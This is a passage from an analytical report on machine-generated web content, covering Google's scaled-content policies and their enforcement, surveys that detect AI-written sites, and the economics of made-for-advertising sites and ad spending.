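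Google revised its page on helpful content on the same day. The page now describes four qualities that raters look for in a page's main content: effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy. Its example of little to no effort is generating large amounts of AI text "without manual oversight or curation," as quoted in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026). That description very nearly fits a content agent. According to *Google changed their helpful content guidelines to emphasize good "Main Content"* (Haynes, 2026), Google also added that fake author profiles suggest a low-quality page.

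A similar idea had appeared earlier in Google's handbook for raters. Zyppy's *Content Effort* quotes a passage in which Google gave the example of someone who runs thousands of existing pages through translation software "without any oversight, manual curation, etc." In 2026, Google made a similar point about generative AI in its advice to site owners.

Google's definition of effort counts human work on the content and also on "the systems powering it". The developer of an elaborate content agent, with automated fact-checks and its own database, could therefore claim a great deal of effort without reading a single article. Google's example weighs against that claim, but it concerns mass production with no curation, and the guidance doesn't cover a carefully built system that nobody supervises.

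These rules do not require human review for a page to appear in Search, and the spam policies do not list failing to check a page as an offence. Google would also struggle to enforce such a requirement. Search Engine Journal explains that a notice saying a human has reviewed the page is not a trustworthy signal, since a content agent can add one too. Google can only look for the results of poor checking, such as errors, repetition and invented authors.

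Publishers have a strong incentive to ignore the advice, because following it would make automated publishing much less profitable. The earlier example assumed a reviewer who earns $20 an hour and reads ten pages in that time, or $2 a page. A reviewer who checks the facts in each thousand-word page might manage only two an hour, at $10 a page. The example assumed the same cost for a cheap article by a human writer, so automation would save almost nothing, and even a slight risk of removal would make the site unprofitable.

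### The enforcement record

Google began enforcing the rule with a burst of manual actions in March 2024. Practical Ecommerce reported "widespread manual penalties" against sites with too much AI-generated and low-grade content. Google doesn't seem to have published a total. Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, looked at about 79,000 sites and counted 1,446 with signs of a manual action, or 1.8%. It found some AI-generated posts on all the penalised sites it tested, and at least 90% of the posts on half of those sites appeared to be AI-generated. This fits the policy, but the company would need the same figures for sites Google didn't penalise to show that AI text made a penalty more likely.

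The core update that began on the same day took 45 days, the longest on Google's record. Elizabeth Tucker, a product director at Google, had projected that the changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In late April, Google reported a 45% reduction. Google measured this itself and published no method that outsiders could repeat. The figure also combines the effects of the core update and the spam policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule on scaled content. If it is accurate, more than half of the content Google considered low-quality remained in search results.

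Google released three spam updates in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026, in March, June, August, September and December. In early October 2026, Ray (2026) counted the first four of that year's updates in *Prediction* and noted that the intervals were getting shorter, but the next update came more than two months later. Frequent updates are poor evidence of success by themselves, because they may mean either that Google has become better at finding spam or that there is more of it to find.

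*The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) describes spam updates as patches for spam that the core ranking system missed. The August update took a little over two days. *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the December update began on December 8 and that Google told site owners in one place that it might take a week and in another that it might take two. Google called it a normal spam update and would not tell Schwartz what share of searches it affected, although it had volunteered the equivalent figure for Panda, to one decimal place, at that update's launch in 2011.

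Google also released large core updates in May and November 2026. The November update ran from November 10 to 24, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete*. Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, reports that most of its effect came on November 13 and 14, and that sites that rose or fell on those days mostly kept moving in the same direction.

Ray had predicted a huge update five weeks earlier, because Google had often changed its documentation before one. She also cited a remark by Illyes at a Google event in Barcelona that scaled content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. She was right about the size, at least by Gabe's account. But Google releases several core updates in most years, so one was likely soon anyway. Nobody has shown that this one was aimed at AI content.

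On November 24, the day its November core update finished, Google announced another due in December. It had never announced a core update in advance before. Google promised better handling of "longer and more complex questions" and better personalised results, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*. Gabe suspects that Google announced the update early because of new British rules on notice. Schwartz expected the core update on December 8, but the spam update came instead.

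### What consultants see

Most of the detailed evidence on which sites these updates hit comes from consultants who help sites recover. Gabe describes four sites that fell in the August 2026 spam update. The first, which lost its rankings suddenly, combined AI-generated text with programmatic pages that software produces by filling a template from a database. It covered what Google calls a "your money or your life" topic, one on which bad information could seriously harm the reader. The other cases include malicious activity and affiliate sites with little content of their own, which earn commission when readers buy something.

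A penalised site can also disappear from Google's AI answers. Gabe says he has seen sites recover from earlier updates once their owners removed the spam, usually after months.

Slow recovery hurts publishers that want to comply more than those that treat their sites as disposable. The example site earned $500 a month, so six months without visitors would cost its owner $3,000, while building a new site would cost about $422. The new site would also need time to find readers, but its owner wouldn't have to work out what Google had objected to, and could have started it before the old one lost its visitors. A magazine with staff and a reputation can't replace its site this way.

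Some of Ray's clients belonged to the first group and did not know that their own tactics, or those of an agency they had hired, broke Google's guidelines. She has seen dozens of sites that had only tried "gray area" methods fall almost as far as pure spam sites. In her experience, mass-produced AI content without oversight was the most common reason that updates hit sites in 2026.

This evidence has serious limits. Gabe keeps his cases anonymous, so nobody else can examine the pages. He found some of the sites himself and heard from others because they had lost traffic. Neither he nor Ray has a count of similar sites that escaped, so their cases can't be used to estimate what share of mass-produced sites Google catches. Both also make their living advising companies about updates, and their customers are unlikely to be typical of content agents, because someone with 50 automated sites has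 little reason to hire a consultant to rescue one of them.

Other data are not much help. Several firms estimate a site's visibility by checking its rankings for a large set of searches, as Sistrix did for eHow in 2011. During the November 2026 update, Gabe found these estimates "all over the place" and blamed poisoned and filtered data. He relied instead on Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. It allows better measurement, but only a site's owner and people the owner admits can see its figures, and outside researchers rarely have that access.

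### A year of product reviews

The best independent study of how updates affect spam predates the policy. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, followed the results for 7,392 product-review searches, such as searches for the best headphones, over a year. It compared results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) with those from a simple search system running on a large sample of the web. This helped check whether the search engines were only reflecting the amount of spam in product reviews across the web.

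A study found that only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in search results did. Pages that relied more on affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Large affiliate spam campaigns had made it into the results of all the search engines studied.

Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect on this spam. The researchers found that publishers adjusted after each change and gradually returned to the results. Google's results still improved somewhat over the year, with less affiliate spam at the end than at the start, although text quality declined across the search engines. Google objected that the study looked only at product reviews, and it emphasized the finding that its own results had improved.

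The objection is fair, since product searches are worth more to advertisers and probably attract more spam than searches for, say, the dates of a war. Affiliate links and simple prose are also imperfect signs of spam, because good reviewers use them too. The study ended before March 2024, so it can't show whether the new policy made the effects of updates last longer. The same method would suit that question well. Researchers could run the same searches every few weeks before and after each spam update, and record how long sites stay demoted and what replaces them.

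### The sites that lost their readers

While Google was tightening its rules, some owners of small sites said it was destroying their sites and leaving the spam in place. Their complaints grew after September 2023, when Google updated a system meant to demote content made for search engines instead of people. Google merged this system into its core rankings in March 2024, and many of the sites that had dropped in search results did not recover.

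The best-known complaint came from HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers. *How Google is killing independent sites like ours* (2024) argues that famous magazines outranked the site with recommendations for products they showed little sign of having tested. HouseFresh later reported that it had lost 91% of its traffic from Google. If its account is right, Google demoted a site that tested products in favor of better-known publishers.

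Google generally answered that its changes improve results. In March 2024, it told site owners that they needed to do nothing special if they had been making satisfying content for people. It accepted feedback through a form until the end of May. That August, it said a new core update took creators' feedback into account and aimed to show useful, original work from small or independent sites. Some sites recovered part of their traffic. In October, Google invited about 20 affected site owners to its headquarters. Several later reported that staff had apologised but couldn't say when, or whether, the sites' traffic would return.

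Google and the site owners could both be right, because an update can remove a lot of spam and still demote many good sites. If 10,000 of 100,000 sites were spam, an update that caught 80% of the spam and wrongly demoted 2% of the other sites would hit 8,000 spam sites and 1,800 legitimate ones. Google could report an 80% drop in spam, but nearly one in five of the demoted sites would be legitimate, and their owners could point to the 2,000 spam sites that remained.

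These numbers are invented, and the real error rate is unknown outside Google. We can't estimate it from the anecdotes, because owners of demoted sites have every reason to think well of their own work and may overrate it. Google's ranking systems work mainly on individual pages but also use some signals about a whole site. A small publisher with a few excellent reviews and many thin pages might therefore lose readers for all of them, and its owner would naturally point to the excellent ones.

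The charge that spam survived is easier to support. In 2025, a year after Google introduced the policy, Brown Brothers was still boasting of its traffic. The company had bought established names, and HouseFresh had complained about Google's trust in such names.

Google could settle part of the dispute by having people review a random sample of the sites each update demotes and publishing the share that were wrongly demoted.

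## A survey of machine-written websites

Outsiders can't see which sites Google demotes, but they can count the machine-written sites that remain. DeGenTWeb is probably the most careful count. He and Govindan classified about 135,000 sites from a web archive and from Bing's search results, and they identified roughly a fifth of the newest sites in the archive as machine-written. The true share is probably higher, because the detector they used fails on text from several of the latest language models.

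### Why the survey judges sites instead of pages

Software for detecting generated text often misclassifies single pages. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that runs a text through two language models. Its score is the improbability of the text according to one model, divided by the improbability of the other model's predictions. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models favour probable words.

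Binoculars alone recognised only 87.0% of the pages on machine-written test sites, so the survey combines 15 pages from each site:

1. A program collects pages and extracts the main text, leaving out menus and footers.
2. It discards pages with little English prose (under 200 tokens, or about 150 words) and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site.
3. If 15 pages remain, Binoculars scores each of them.
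4. The program reduces the scores to nine numbers: the 10th percentile, the 20th, and so on up to the 90th.
5. A simple classifier weighs the nine numbers and decides whether the site is machine-written.

He and Govindan trained and tested the classifier on sites whose origin they knew. The human-written sites were 10,000 that Common Crawl, a public web archive, copied in October 2014, long before ChatGPT. For most of the machine-written sites, they took 1,172 real sites and replaced the main text of each page with generated text on the same subject. They ran 30 trials, each time training on half of the sites and testing on the rest. In about nine trials out of ten, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosts the Bible, which appears so often in language models'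 training data that the models assign every verse a high probability.

With only one page per site, the same method missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human ones. More pages help because the detector's mistakes partly cancel out. If a majority vote of 15 pages decided the label, and the detector recognised each generated page with a probability of 87% and made independent errors, the vote would miss about one machine-written site in 4,500. The survey's actual miss rate is far higher, probably because pages on the same site share a subject and style, so the detector repeats its mistakes.

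If 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written sites, one in six of the sites it flags will be human-written, even if it catches every machine-written site. With a false positive rate of 0.12%, that falls to one in 45. But the 0.12% rate comes from sites archived in 2014, and modern marketing sites, with their formulaic prose, might be misclassified more often.

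The method achieves this accuracy by covering fewer sites. Only 117,069 of the roughly 1.3 million archived sites in the sample had 15 suitable pages. The results don't cover sites in other languages or small sites, such as a café's five-page site.

### The results from Common Crawl and Bing

Of those 117,069 sites, 7.3% were machine-written. The sample runs from January 2020 to July 2026 and includes many sites older than ChatGPT. He and Govindan also grouped the sites by the date of the earliest page sampled from each, which roughly indicates when the site started. The machine-written share was 2.0% for sites from the second half of 2022, 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for those from early 2026. The 20.9% figure therefore applies only to new sites, not to the web as a whole.

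The fall since early 2025 is hard to interpret. The 2026 group has only 2,839 sites, but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain the fall. He and Govindan suspect that site owners have moved to newer models that the detector misses.

The second sample came from the top 20 results of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites that could be classified, 13.6% were machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These last two figures may make machine-written sites seem more common than they were, because a single site is enough for a search to count. The 2,470 machine-written sites had an average of 6.1 links each, or about 15,000 of a possible 200,000 results (7.5%). The real share could be higher, since about 41,000 other sites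 in the results had too few usable pages to classify.

Bing ranked the machine-written sites almost as high as the rest, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. It apparently did little to demote them within the top 20. But the sample would not include a site that Bing had demoted to the fifth page of results or removed, so the survey can't rule out that Bing penalizes machine-written sites.

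Two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results used addresses that were in the Internet Archive before 2023. A third of those addresses had been unused or dormant. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Reusing an old address in this way is close to what Google's rule on expired domains prohibits.

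Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, tested how Google ranks AI text, which the survey did not do. It ran its own AI detector on about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) reports that pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. In a wider sample, Google had indexed 40% of such pages, compared with 49% of pages with little AI text. Pages with low or moderate AI content also appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more. Law thinks AI pages do worse mainly because they tend to be lower in quality, but notes that they may also be on newer or less trusted sites. Either explanation would fit Google's policy on AI text.

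Neither study can show what the results would look like without spam rules. Google and Bing may have removed ten times as many machine-written sites as they left, or hardly any. To find out, researchers could follow a group of new machine-written sites from launch and record how many a search engine removes, and when.

### Why other estimates run from 10% to 74%

In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite reports that 49.9% of English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated, a much higher figure than He and Govindan's. The firm ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl and counted an article if most of its text appeared to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. The figures differ partly because Graphite counts articles while He and Govindan count sites, so a site with 20,000 posts has 20,000 chances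 of entering Graphite's sample but counts only once in theirs. Graphite also excludes pages that aren't articles, such as shop pages, and includes AI articles from sites written mostly by people.

Ahrefs reported an even higher figure using a looser definition. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, found some AI text on 74.2% of new English pages, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-generated. Because any AI text puts a page in the AI group, a detector that misreads one paragraph can misclassify a human-written page. The study used a detector that Ahrefs was about to offer to its customers.

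Two studies disagree about how much of the web is written with AI, although both used Common Crawl and Pangram's free detector, Open Pangram. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. The figure was 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew warns that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share in August 2026 at 24% across all languages and 33% for English-only pages.

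The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different pages and treated errors differently. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive, and adjusted for generated pages that the detector misses, about a quarter of those in English. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the same two adjustments would raise Pew's 10% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 33%, so the studies probably also differ in how readily they flag a page. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones from that period, although they had set it to flag 1% of human text in a standard test. They corrected their estimate for these false alarms, but a search engine that used such a detector without correction would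 penalise many human-written pages.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was spreading faster than before. Both can be right, because Graphite measures new articles and the other study measures everything in the archive. If half of all new articles are generated, the generated share of the whole web keeps rising as they accumulate. Almost four fifths of the increase came from sites that few important sites link to. Search engines have long treated links as a sign of trust, so much of this text may have few readers.

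### What the sites earn from

In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. He and Govindan looked for ad code and links on up to three pages of each site across both samples:

| Found on the site | Machine-written | Other |
|---|---|---|
| AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic, another entry-level ad service | 2.4% | 0.9% |
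| Premium ad companies | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and membership tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

Machine-written sites carried premium ads less often than other sites. The gap remains when only editorial sites are compared, where 9.0% of the machine-written sites and 14.7% of the others carried premium ads. Premium ad companies may reject machine-written sites, or the sites may be too small to apply.

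About 36% of the machine-written sites offered services such as plumbing or building restoration, 29% were editorial and 10% relied on affiliate links, so most were not publishers. This helps explain why so few carried AdSense, since a plumber wants phone calls and has little reason to show ads. It is also a good reason not to equate machine-written pages with spam. A generated page that correctly explains how to turn off a leaking boiler probably helps the reader and complies with Google's rule.

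The clearest sign of mass production is shared AdSense accounts. Among sites whose AdSense account number the researchers could read, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared it with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the others. The true rates must be higher, because the researchers could detect a shared account only if both sites were in their data.

The largest group was the cluster described earlier, which had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts. Each site had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts and credited all of them to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Fourteen of the sites used six different combinations of web software, so software alone would not have shown that the sites were connected.

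Another group of 32 sites carried no ads or affiliate links. They ran on identical software and linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to site owners who want to rank higher in search results. An ad network has no leverage over these sites, but a search engine can make them worthless by ignoring their links.

### The models that escape

He and Govindan first tested their method in 2025 on sites from Wix, a commercial site builder, and it caught nearly all of them. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the researchers generated 67 new sites with it, and their method missed every one. The median page's Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, above 0.902, a usual cut-off below which a page is classed as generated.

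They then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. Their method missed every site by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did better with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, missing at most 29% of each model's sites. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but missing all 35 sites by the first five models leaves little doubt that the method fails on them. Visokay and colleagues also estimate that Binoculars does barely better than guessing on individual web pages. The survey's counts are therefore lower bounds, perhaps well below the true figures.

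The method would probably also miss content agents that rewrite other people's articles, and better detection of new models would not fix this. In a test on 328 sites where a model had polished human text, which He and Govindan did not want to flag, the classifier flagged at most three in each trial. Rewriting someone else's article changes the text in almost the same way.

Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the new Wix sites and correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test that mixed generated and human text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. But He and Govindan paid Pangram about $100 to classify the 1,320 pages, or 7.6 cents each. At that rate, classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars.

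Pangram has since become more expensive. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* lists the latest version at $0.05 per 100 words, or 55 cents for a 1,100-word page. Gemini 3.8 Flash can write such a page for just over half a cent, so checking it costs about 100 times as much as writing it.

Sampling makes checking large sites more affordable. Checking 15 pages of the earlier example site at Pangram's new price would cost $8.25, compared with about $56 to generate all 10,000 pages. But a search engine would have to check human-written sites too, and checking 100 million sites at $8.25 each would cost $825 million. Google would presumably build its own detector and pay far less, but it would have to update it as new models came out.

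### Looking at structure instead of words

A detector might stay effective longer if it ignored wording and looked at how a text is organised. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tested this approach on company blogs. He took 2,250 posts from before ChatGPT and had five AI models each write a version of every post from a short brief. Another model then answered a fixed set of questions about each post, such as whether the thesis appeared before the first section. The AI posts tended to announce their structure, contrast a modern method with an outdated one, and restate the thesis at the end.

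A classifier using 176 structural features scored 97.0 out of 100 on a measure that weights human and AI posts equally. Madler then had each model reword its own posts while keeping the content, and the score fell only to 96.1. Rewording can defeat a detector that relies on word choice. In an earlier experiment he cites, it cut one detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

Despite its score of 97.0, the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts in the test set (6.9%), which is a serious problem for enforcement. Its other nine errors, out of 1,740 test posts in all, were AI posts that it took for human writing. Combining many posts from each site might reduce the rate of wrongly flagged human posts, as it did for He and Govindan, but the classifier could make the same error on every post from a company with a tidy house style.

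Structure may also be easier to disguise than the rewording test suggests. Madler's models kept the original argument and changed only the phrasing, but a publisher who has read the study could tell a model to leave out the opening thesis and the closing summary. Madler also did not test any of the five models that completely escaped He and Govindan's method. Madler runs a company that sells a product for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing content so that AI answers cite it, although he has published his code and prompts for others to check.

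Structural detection also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 13,500 posts took 148,500 calls to a language model, or 11 per post, while a content agent may need only one call to write a post.

### From detection to enforcement

Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes across the whole web. Among ten million human-written sites, a false positive rate of 0.12% would produce 12,000 wrongful flags, and a rate of 6.9% would produce 690,000. Owners get no notice of an automatic demotion, so it would be safer to use the flags to choose which sites a person should review, though even 12,000 reviews would be a lot of work.

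A search engine also has evidence that doesn't depend on recognising AI text. In the Bing sample, machine-written sites that were active before ChatGPT's release had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after it as before, while the median for other sites was 0.7. He and Govindan had to infer this from an archive, but Google's crawler can record when it first finds each page. Google also runs AdSense, so it can see which sites pay into the same account. It could have found the cluster of 18 sites this way, without a text detector.

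None of this evidence shows whether the pages are useful, which is the main test in Google's policy on scaled content. Someone would still have to read a few of the posts about eggs and check whether they are accurate.

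## Ad networks and made-for-advertising sites

The ad industry uses the term "made-for-advertising sites" for websites that pay to attract visitors and then show them as many ads as possible. These sites don't need traffic from Google's search results, so a search penalty has almost no effect on them. Stopping them is therefore mainly up to the companies that sell, carry and buy the ads.

### How an ad reaches a page, and who takes a cut

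Several companies stand between the advertiser and the page in a programmatic sale. The publisher's ad server, the program that decides what fills each ad space, offers the space to one or more exchanges. The exchanges send a description of the page and the reader to the advertisers' buying platforms. Many advertisers also pay a verification company to check whether a person could see the ad and whether the page suits the brand.

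According to the ANA, buying platforms and data suppliers kept 14 to 18 cents of each advertising dollar in early 2026, exchanges kept 12 or 13, and sellers received 71 to 73. Advertisers pay agency and ad-serving fees on top of that. AdSense combines several of these steps. Google pays the publisher 80% of what remains after the buying platform's fee. Google's own buying platform keeps about 15% on average, which leaves the publisher with about 68%.

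### What the networks require

AdSense has no minimum traffic requirement. Applicants need their own site with original content, and Google's publisher policies then apply to every page that carries its ads. The policies prohibit ads on pages that copy other people's work without adding commentary, curation or some other value, pages with little content of value, and pages with more advertising than content. Like the search rules, they do not prohibit AI text or require a person to check it. Publishers may buy visitors, except from certain sources, such as schemes that pay people to click.

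Mediavine and Raptive, which manage advertising for independent websites, are more selective. Mediavine long required 50,000 visits a month and Raptive 100,000 page views, though both now accept some smaller sites. Both say they reject sites filled with mass-produced AI text but let writers use AI as an aid. The example site from earlier, with 100,000 visits a month, would have met either threshold, so the rule on AI text would have been its main obstacle.

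Mediavine and Raptive have a commercial reason to be stricter than AdSense. They sell advertisers access to a limited group of publishers, and a few bad sites could damage the reputation of the whole group. AdSense, by contrast, makes its money by serving a wide range of sites. This difference probably helps explain why He and Govindan found premium ad companies on so few machine-written sites.

### The arithmetic of bought visitors

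Made-for-advertising sites typically get their visitors from Taboola, which places grids of sponsored links under news articles, or from paid ads on social networks, according to Marketing Brew's *Trade groups band together to define made for advertising sites* (2023). The business works if a visitor brings in more than the click cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a click costs $0.03 and the visitor sees 30 ads, for which the site earns $1.50 per 1,000. The visit earns

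30 × $1.50 / 1,000 = $0.045,

so the owner makes 1.5 cents. If ad prices fall by a third, to $1.00 per 1,000, the visit earns exactly what the click cost and the profit is gone.

At the original price, the owner needs more than 20 ads per visitor to make a profit. Playwire's average of 13 ads a visit would bring in just under two cents and lose the owner about a cent. These sites are crowded with ads because their owners pay for visitors, and an owner can't easily remove ads without going out of business.

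Not all made-for-advertising sites are obscure. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* describes a version of *Forbes* at a separate web address, "www3", that got more than 70% of its readers through paid links. An article on the normal site showed about 3 to 10 ads. On www3, a reader who clicked through a 52-slide slideshow saw more than 200, including 27 for *New York Times* subscriptions. At the prices in the earlier example, 200 ads would earn 30 cents, enough to buy ten more visitors.

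The cost of writing matters much less to made-for-advertising sites that buy their traffic than to sites that rely on search traffic. In March 2026 DoubleVerify exposed AutoBait, a network of more than 200 made-for-advertising sites whose articles cost about $2.25 each, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026). At 1.5 cents a visit, such an article pays for itself after 150 visits. A $10 article written by a person would need 667, which is still few for a publisher that can buy as many clicks as its budget allows. Language models lower the costs of a business that was already viable without them.

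An ad network can hurt these owners badly, because they pay for clicks before they get paid for ads. Suppose an owner buys 100,000 clicks a month for $3,000 and earns $4,500. If the network closes the account and keeps the last month's income, the owner loses the $3,000 already spent, or two months' profit. Let h again be the monthly chance of removal. Ignoring set-up costs, the expected monthly profit is

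(1 − h) × $4,500 − $3,000,

which turns negative when h exceeds one third. The threshold for the five-cent site that waited for searchers was 50% on the same terms. If ad prices fall by a fifth, the threshold here drops to about 17%.

### The ANA's 2023 study

In June 2023, advertisers learned from the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) how much they were spending on these sites. The association had asked its members for log-level data, the records of each ad. Sixty-seven companies volunteered, but only 21 overcame the legal and technical obstacles to getting their own data from their suppliers. Their records covered 35.5 billion ads and $123 million of spending between September 2022 and January 2023.

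Made-for-advertising sites showed 21% of the ads and received 15% of the money. If the ANA averaged both shares in the same way, an ad on one of these sites cost about a third less than an ad elsewhere. The ANA partly blamed advertisers for judging their campaigns by how many ads they got per dollar. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check by hand.

The ANA also applied the 15% to the whole $88 billion market for ads on the open web (excluding search and closed platforms such as Meta's) and arrived at $13 billion a year. That is a large extrapolation from 21 volunteers whose combined spending was about 0.1% of the market.

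Three months later, the ANA and three other trade bodies agreed on a definition. *Leading trade groups define made for advertising websites*, published by ISBA, the British advertisers' association, lists the usual signs: ads that fill at least 30% of a desktop page, ads that refresh rapidly, and a high share of paid traffic. A page that is 40% advertising has more content than ads, so it could meet this description without breaking Google's rule.

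The definition depends mostly on a site's advertising and traffic, and little on its writing. Chris Kane of Jounce Media, a research firm whose list of such sites many buyers use, told Digiday, a trade news site, "If the advertising experience is ridiculous, that’s made-for-advertising." His firm lists a site that meets any one of three criteria: twice the average dependence on paid traffic, twice the average density of ads, or ads at least 50% less likely than average to lead to a sale. A content agent with free search traffic and four ads a page would probably not meet either of the first two.

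### Did the money really leave?

The ANA has published regular benchmarks since 2024, and on its figures the share of spending on these sites fell steeply before rising again:

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Share of spending | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 21 | 15% | Average across advertisers |
| First benchmark, June 2024 | 11 | 4% | Media spending |
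| April to September 2024 | 21 | 6.2% | Average, web ads only |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | 0.5% | All channels, after other losses |
| October to December 2025 | 35 | 0.4% | All channels, after other losses |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | 1.1% | All channels, after other losses |

The latest separate figure for made-for-advertising sites is the one for early 2026. The ANA (2026) announced that a record 45.1% of spending reached ads of acceptable quality in the second quarter, but its announcement gave no share for these sites.

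The last column matters because the ANA changed what it was measuring. For the recent figures, it first subtracts fees, ads shown to bots, ads it can't measure and ads nobody could see, then counts made-for-advertising sites in what remains. In early 2026, 44.4% of spending remained after those subtractions, so the reported 1.1% of all spending was 2.5% of what remained. Connected television, which has almost none of these sites, took 47.5% of all spending. If the subtractions removed about the same share of television spending as of other spending, the share for websites and apps alone was close to 5%. On that estimate, the share fell by about two thirds from 2023, while the headline figures show a fall of more than 90%.

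Some press reports also seem to conflict because they use different measures. For the first quarter of 2025, MediaPost (2025) reported a share of 0.4%, while Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* gave a median of 2.3%.

There is decent evidence that the participating advertisers withdrew from made-for-advertising sites. In the ANA's 2024 data, the median advertiser's share of spending on these sites had fallen from 10% to 1.1%, and 59% of advertisers spent less than 1% of their web budgets on them. Advertisers had also moved money from open auctions to private ones, where a buyer deals with selected sellers. Private deals accounted for 59% of spending outside television, up from 41%. A year later, the ANA found that 1.40% of spending in open auctions went to made-for-advertising sites, compared with 0.41% in private ones.

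Promises to withdraw from made-for-advertising sites were less reliable. Omnicom, one of the world's largest advertising groups, said in December 2023 that its media agencies were weeding these sites out. The following month, Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* (2024) showed that an Omnicom agency had placed Tropicana ads on one of them. Some advertisers barely changed. In the third quarter of 2025, the worst 25% of participants still spent between 3.3% and 27.4% of their web budgets on these sites.

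Relabelling is harder to rule out. The ANA relies on a list from DeepSee, a company whose chief executive advised on the trade bodies' definition, and a site owner could try to get off the list by removing some ads. But the arithmetic above limits this tactic, since an owner who pays three cents a click cannot cover that cost by showing each visitor 15 ads. Removing ads would work better for sites that get free visitors from search or Google's Discover feed, as many automated sites do.

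The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an industry body that fights ad fraud, worked with the ANA to estimate how much advertisers spend on AI slop. It defined slop as low-value, mass-produced content, generated mainly by AI to make money, with little or no human input. Using the same advertisers' data, TAG estimated slop's share of open-web spending at 2.4% when it classified whole websites, and at 1.3% when it examined individual pages and had people verify the ones that software had flagged. It found that 88% of this slop was also on made-for-advertising sites. The remaining 12% comes to between 0.16% and 0.29% of spending, so sites that count as slop but not as made-for-advertising can't account for much of the fall in made-for-advertising sites' share since 2023.

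TAG's estimate for AI slop is hard to reconcile with the 1.1% for made-for-advertising sites, though TAG describes the two as comparable in size. If 88% of the slop also counts as made-for-advertising, that overlap alone is between 1.1% and 2.1% of spending, which equals or exceeds the whole made-for-advertising share. The likely reason is that TAG counted only the open web, while the 1.1% is a share of all spending, including television. This is further evidence that 1.1% is too low for websites.

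The sample is the strongest reason for doubt, because companies that extract their own ad records are probably more careful than most. They spent $160 million in early 2026, which at an annual rate is about half a percent of the market as estimated by the ANA. When the number of participants rose from 35 to 66, the measured share of spending that went to made-for-advertising sites rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. If the original 35 all stayed and kept their average of 0.4%, the 31 newcomers would have averaged 1.9%. The ANA treats the increase as a warning about new kinds of made-for-advertising site, such as AI slop. It could test this by publishing the change for returning advertisers alone.

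AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA* contrasts the first benchmark with DoubleVerify's count of its own customers' ads, which showed a 19% increase on made-for-advertising sites during 2023. The increase suggests that the 11 advertisers who volunteered for the ANA's sample did not represent the wider market. It doesn't show that the ANA's study had no effect, because half of that year came before the ANA published anything. The advertisers in the sample cut their spending on these sites a lot, but nobody has shown that the market as a whole did the same.

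### NewsGuard's count of AI content farms

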